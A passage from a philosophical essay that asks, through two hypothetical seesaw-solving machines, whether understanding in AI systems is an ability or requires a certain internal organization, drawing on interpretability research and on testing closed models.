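Defenders of the ability view could still try to explain why Beam seems better. Suppose programmers retrain both machines for a video game in which balance depends on the square of the distance. Beam has one rule to change and Quilt has 10,000, so Beam will probably learn faster. *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence* (2024) allows for such differences. It defines understanding by what a system can do, but adds "catalysts", aids to understanding inside or outside the system. It measures a system's ability to learn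 by its ability to produce these catalysts.

But a slow learner can understand levers perfectly once she has learned about them, so learning a new law quickly differs from understanding the old one well. Someone who holds the ability view should therefore credit both machines with understanding levers, and Beam with the further ability to learn new laws quickly.

### Requiring some organization

Anyone who thinks that Quilt does not understand levers has to say what it lacks. Grzankowski's proposal is that thinking requires a system to use its symbols because of what they mean. When a soprano sings a word that means "love" and a glass shatters, the meaning has nothing to do with it, since the same note would have broken the glass whatever the word meant. Grzankowski uses the philosopher Fred Dretske's work to explain how meaning could make a difference:

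1. An internal state reliably indicates something. For example, a state in an animal's brain occurs when there is fruit overhead.
2. The animal does better when this state makes it reach up, so over time the state comes to cause reaching.
3. The state now represents fruit, and it causes reaching *because* it indicates fruit.

Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause. In a thermostat, a drop in temperature bends a metal strip, which switches on the boiler. The drop in temperature is the *triggering* cause. The *structuring* cause explains why bending the strip switches on the boiler at all, which is that an engineer wired it that way because the strip's shape indicates the temperature. The engineer supplies the meaning in a thermostat, but learning or evolution can supply it in an animal, and Grzankowski thinks training could supply it in a neural network.

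This account does not exclude Quilt. Quilt has a state that is active only when the weights are 30 kg and 20 kg, and training linked that state to multiplying by 1.5 because doing so gave the right answers. Quilt therefore uses its symbols because of what they mean, in 10,000 separate cases. But if a programmer had written Beam's one rule by hand, Beam's symbols would have only borrowed meaning, like a thermostat's. Dretske's condition separates trained machines from programmed ones, even if their present organization is identical. Grzankowski does not claim to have necessary and sufficient conditions for intelligence, so this does not refute him, but the case against Quilt needs more than this account.

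Grzankowski also judges particular processes, such as one used by GPT-2 Small, a small language model. Given a sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and John then hands some milk to someone, the model can finish it with Mary's name. Researchers found that it does this by noting the names, discarding any that occur twice, and producing the one that is left. Grzankowski thinks this is closer to mechanical pattern matching than to competence with language. A competent speaker might instead use the information that John is the giver and that people don't usually give things to themselves. However, the ability view can also explain Grzankowski's verdict. If a sentence mentions both people twice, discarding repeated names leaves nobody to receive the milk, so the process is poor partly because it fails in ordinary cases.

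Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines representation more exactly. A system represents a feature of the world if one of its internal states carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour concerning the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. A map of Toronto meets these conditions for someone who uses it to find her way home from wherever she starts. It would not meet them if she could only use it to soak up spilled milk, even though it would carry the same information about the streets.

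Yetman measures information by how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*),

where *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X*, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is what remains once we know *Y*. If a child is equally likely to have any of four weights, the uncertainty is 2 bits. An internal state that narrows the possibilities to two leaves 1 bit, so it carries 1 bit of information about her weight.

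Quilt's states carry plenty of information about weights and help to cause its answers. Each state supports correct answers only for its own pair of weights, but Yetman accepts that behaviour can be robust in a narrow or wide range of circumstances. On this account, Quilt may have 10,000 narrow representations, though it has no single state for the first child's weight that contributes to every answer about her.

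Goldstein and Levinstein consider five conditions, drawn from rival theories of representation, that come closer to requiring such a state. The internal states must carry information, cause behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a selection process such as evolution or training. Quilt meets the conditions on information, causation and selection. It need not meet the condition on structure, because its states for 30 kg and 31 kg could differ as much as its states for 30 kg and 90 kg. It also doesn't reason from one case to another.

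To exclude Quilt, we could therefore require a system to have separate states for weight and distance that it can combine to answer any question about a lever. This requirement is not chauvinistic about brains or algorithms, since Ruth and Ines both meet it and a Martian or a silicon chip could too. But Quilt has every ability that Beam has, so defenders of the requirement must deny that those abilities are enough for understanding. They need a reason for this beyond finding Quilt strange.

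Goldstein and Levinstein add that beliefs and desires require stable dispositions to act as well as representations. They conclude that language models have robust representations but leave open whether the models have such dispositions, partly because a slight change in a prompt can change a model's behaviour. Similarly, a machine with Beam's states would not understand levers if it guessed instead of using them. A plausible organization view therefore requires both the right organization and the ability that normally goes with it.

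### A structure that is enough

A more cautious position is that a particular structure is sufficient for understanding but may not be necessary. Yetman presents his four conditions as sufficient but perhaps not necessary for representation, although he leaves open what they imply about understanding.

Beckmann and Queloz argue this way about the small network that learned modular addition, comparing its circuit with conditions that epistemologists have placed on understanding why something is so. The circuit relies on facts of geometry, brings many sums under one principle, replaces a store of memorized cases, and gives correct answers to new ones. They conclude that it functionally satisfies the main conditions. They also distinguish "crystallized" understanding, which a system has already acquired, from the "fluid" kind needed to find a new principle on the spot, in answer to the complaint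 that the circuit cannot adapt after training.

This position avoids chauvinism because it implies very little about systems without the structure. If Beam's rule is sufficient for understanding levers, then Beam understands them, but this doesn't tell us whether Quilt does.

The hardest case is a system that has the relevant structure but does not rely on it. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on how language models judge syllogisms, arguments in which a conclusion is drawn from two premises. Researchers found a circuit that correctly tracks whether an argument is valid. But models are less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as that all apples are "vegetations" and all vegetations are institutions, because mechanisms that respond to the content outweigh the circuit.

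If having the circuit were sufficient for understanding validity, the model would understand validity even while it rejected valid arguments. A distracted student could likewise understand validity and still reject a valid argument. But if the circuit almost never determined the model's answers, it would be hard to justify saying that the model understands validity. Defenders of a mechanism-based criterion can add that the circuit must normally control the answers, but then they require an ability as well as a circuit.

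### A different kind for machines

Perhaps people and machines do not understand in the same sense. *Six misconceptions about large language models* distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from human-like understanding, which is embodied and involves experience. It denies that language models have the human-like kind. Beckmann and Queloz also call for conceptions of understanding "decoupled from the specificities of human understanding", though mainly because of how models mix their mechanisms.

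This would end some disputes in which each side has a different kind of understanding in mind. A sceptic who says a model has never pushed a crowbar and a supporter who says it can calculate the force needed may both be right. It would also remove the temptation to deny that a machine understands because it lacks something that matters only in people.

However, the distinction between functional and experiential understanding does not separate people from machines. An engineer who applies her knowledge of levers to many tasks has functional understanding in the same sense that a machine might, whether or not she also has experiential understanding. We can therefore use the same test of functional understanding for both. If we used wholly separate standards for people and machines, we also could not explain why meeting either one counts as *understanding*. Block made the same objection to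 defining pain separately for each species.

The distinction also doesn't help with Beam and Quilt, because both are machines. We would still have to decide whether the standard for machines refers to abilities or to organization. *Understanding Large Language Models* points out that a machine can understand according to an account based on abilities but not according to one based on internal models.

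### Could a real patchwork be that good?

A defender of the ability view can reply that Quilt is unrealistic. If every real system that handled levers as well as Beam had some internal organization connecting the cases, that would explain why a patchwork seems suspicious without making organization part of what understanding is. Similarly, the laws of nature rule out a horse-sized animal with nothing to carry oxygen round its body, but having a circulation is not part of the definition of being that size.

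Arithmetic supports this reply. Quilt needs 10,000 rules for two children. If four children sit on the seesaw, it needs one for every combination of four weights, which is 100⁴, or 100 million. If training questions come up at random, Quilt needs an average of about 98,000 questions to see every pair of weights, but about 1.9 billion to see every combination of four. With much less training, Quilt would have gaps that an examiner could find.

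The problem is worse in conversation. Suppose someone mentions that the plank weighs 10 kg, changes the subject, and later asks where the children should sit. Quilt needs separate rules for every combination of earlier remarks that might affect the answer, unless something inside it passes the new information to every relevant rule. That would connect its rules, but without it Quilt grows towards the size of Block's conversation machine, which would not fit in the universe.

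Quilt is therefore realistic only if it answers a narrow range of questions. But within a narrow range, even Beam is not a clear case of understanding. A machine that can only place two children on a seesaw is much like the spreadsheet that divides one number by another.

The reply needs some care, because a patchwork can be perfect in a subject that is closed but not trivial, such as Othello. A legal move in Othello has to trap a line of the opponent's discs, so we could write a separate rule for each combination of square, direction and number of trapped discs. Only 960 rules are needed to identify every legal move on every possible board.

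Othello-GPT may do something similar. Goldstein and Levinstein cite Lin and colleagues (2024), who suggested that the network computes its moves from the board using thousands of special rules instead of a few principles. Beckmann and Queloz mention some of these, including rules that detect particular board patterns and units that track how far the game has progressed. The network still almost never makes an illegal move.

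Goldstein and Levinstein think the special rules may make Othello-GPT's behaviour "less psychological". But Othello-GPT differs from Quilt because many of its rules draw on a shared representation of the board, which connects its cases even if no single principle does.

The supposed law that no real system can do well without a principle is therefore more defensible if weakened to say that a system handling a wide and changing range of cases must have some states that many of its answers share. Nobody has proved this for language models, but the arithmetic gives good reason to expect it. If true, it would justify a practical test for shared states, but not one for a particular algorithm or format.

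### Explanation, economy and trust

Some people will still feel that Beam has something valuable that Quilt lacks, whether or not Quilt could exist. One suggestion is that the difference lies in how we can explain their answers. Yetman gives the example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder by many different routes. If we attribute to it a goal and a sense of where things are, one explanation covers all the routes, whereas a description of its nerve cells would differ for each. Similarly, one explanation covers every answer Beam gives, but we need 10,000 to cover Quilt's answers about two children.

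By itself, this shows only that Beam is easier for *us* to understand, not that Beam understands levers better. A stronger version of the argument is about why each system gives the answers it does. Beam's answers depend on its representing the principle that a seesaw balances when weight times distance is equal on both sides. Quilt can state this principle when asked, but doesn't use it to place the children.

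The working definition, which requires a grasp of connections, does not settle whether this matters. Quilt grasps connections if "grasp" only names a set of abilities, but not if grasping a connection means having an internal representation of it that produces the answers. Quilt is the best reason for making organization part of understanding. The crane engineer is the best reason against it, because it is hard to claim that someone with thirty years of successful cranes never grasped how levers work.

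Beckmann and Queloz think that people, unlike language models, strive to explain as much as possible with as few principles as possible, and that this drive for economy is a mark of mature understanding. They quote Einstein, who called such economy the "grand aim of all science". But an aim of science need not be a condition on understanding a particular subject. A mechanic who understands engines may never have tried to reduce what she knows to a few axioms. Economy is also a matter of degree, so requiring a certain amount of it would exclude some people whose methods are merely long-winded.

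They connect economy with trust. We can rely on a mind that uses a few unifying principles, they argue, but even broad success in a language model may hide many shortcuts. This is a good reason to worry about real models, but it does not apply to Beam and Quilt, whose answers are equally reliable by definition. An inspector can check Beam's one rule in a minute, but would have to go through 10,000 rules to check Quilt. Economy makes it easier to find out whether a system deserves trust, so it counts as evidence, as we would expect on the ability view.

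Grzankowski offers an example in which the mechanism seems to matter in itself. Two models decide on mortgages, and neither has approved any Hispanic American applicants. One responds to a bizarre, financially irrelevant property that by chance coincides perfectly with being a Hispanic American applicant. The other represents applicants' ethnicity and uses it to reject them. Both models are unacceptable, but only the second implements racism, a difference Grzankowski considers morally relevant on its own.

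This is a good argument against judging a model only by its record, but a weaker one against judging it by everything it *would* do. Because the coincidence is a fluke, there could be a Hispanic American applicant without the bizarre property, and the two models would treat that applicant differently. Beam and Quilt never differ in this way. Even if a mechanism can make a decision racist, that doesn't settle whether a mechanism can make a correct answer about levers a case of understanding.

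### Models that nobody can open

The four positions have different consequences for the three-tier framework and for models whose internals an examiner cannot read.

| Position | Verdict on Quilt | Reading of the three tiers | If nobody can read the internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding is an ability | Understands levers as well as Beam | Evidence that a model will handle new cases | Test its behaviour more widely |
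| It also requires some organization | Fails if nothing connects its rules | Requirements on causal roles, with the format left open | Infer the organization from behaviour, provisionally |
| A certain structure is sufficient | None | Sufficient conditions | Look for other evidence, since nobody can confirm the structure |
| People and machines understand in different senses | Depends on the standard for machines | Criteria for machines only | Depends on whether that standard mentions internals |

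Beckmann and Queloz's wording is ambiguous and gives some support to each of the first three readings. Their call for new conceptions fits the idea of a separate standard for machines. None of these positions requires the strictest reading, that nothing could have conceptual understanding unless it encoded features as directions.

Goldstein and Levinstein think that people who define beliefs by internal representations will have an easier time with language models than interpretationists will, since researchers can inspect the models so thoroughly. Outsiders usually lack this advantage with commercial models, because they can only type questions and cannot examine the internals.

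Yetman argues that no behaviour is conclusive evidence of organization. In his example, Maha has to pick up her children from school on the way home from work, by a route she has never driven. If she arrives home with them, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every street or followed a rule such as taking every second right turn. She may also fail to arrive despite having a perfect map, because she met roadworks.

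This rules out certainty but not good evidence. If Maha arrives after ten minutes, she did not try every street. If she can do the same from anywhere in the city despite roadworks, she is probably not following the turning rule either. Broad competence is evidence of shared states in a closed model in the same way, so someone who requires organization for understanding can still reach a provisional verdict. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) proposes getting another kind of evidence from outputs alone, by measuring whether a model's explanations track reality or are merely consistent with one another.

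On the ability view, understanding is harder to test in a closed model, but no harder to define. The standard in *Understanding Understanding* shows how much testing this involves. If a model averages 0.75 on 600 randomly chosen questions, each scored between 0 and 1, an examiner can be 95% confident that its true average is above 0.7. To be equally confident that it gives ridiculous answers less than once in 1,000 questions, she needs about 3,000 questions with no ridiculous answers.

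A model could meet this standard and still have a serious gap. Suppose Quilt is missing one of its 10,000 rules and gives a ridiculous answer whenever two children have the pair of weights that rule should cover. A test of 3,000 random seesaw questions would miss the gap about 74% of the time. An examiner who could look inside and see a patchwork of rules would know to test all 10,000 pairs of weights, whether or not she thinks a patchwork can understand seesaws.
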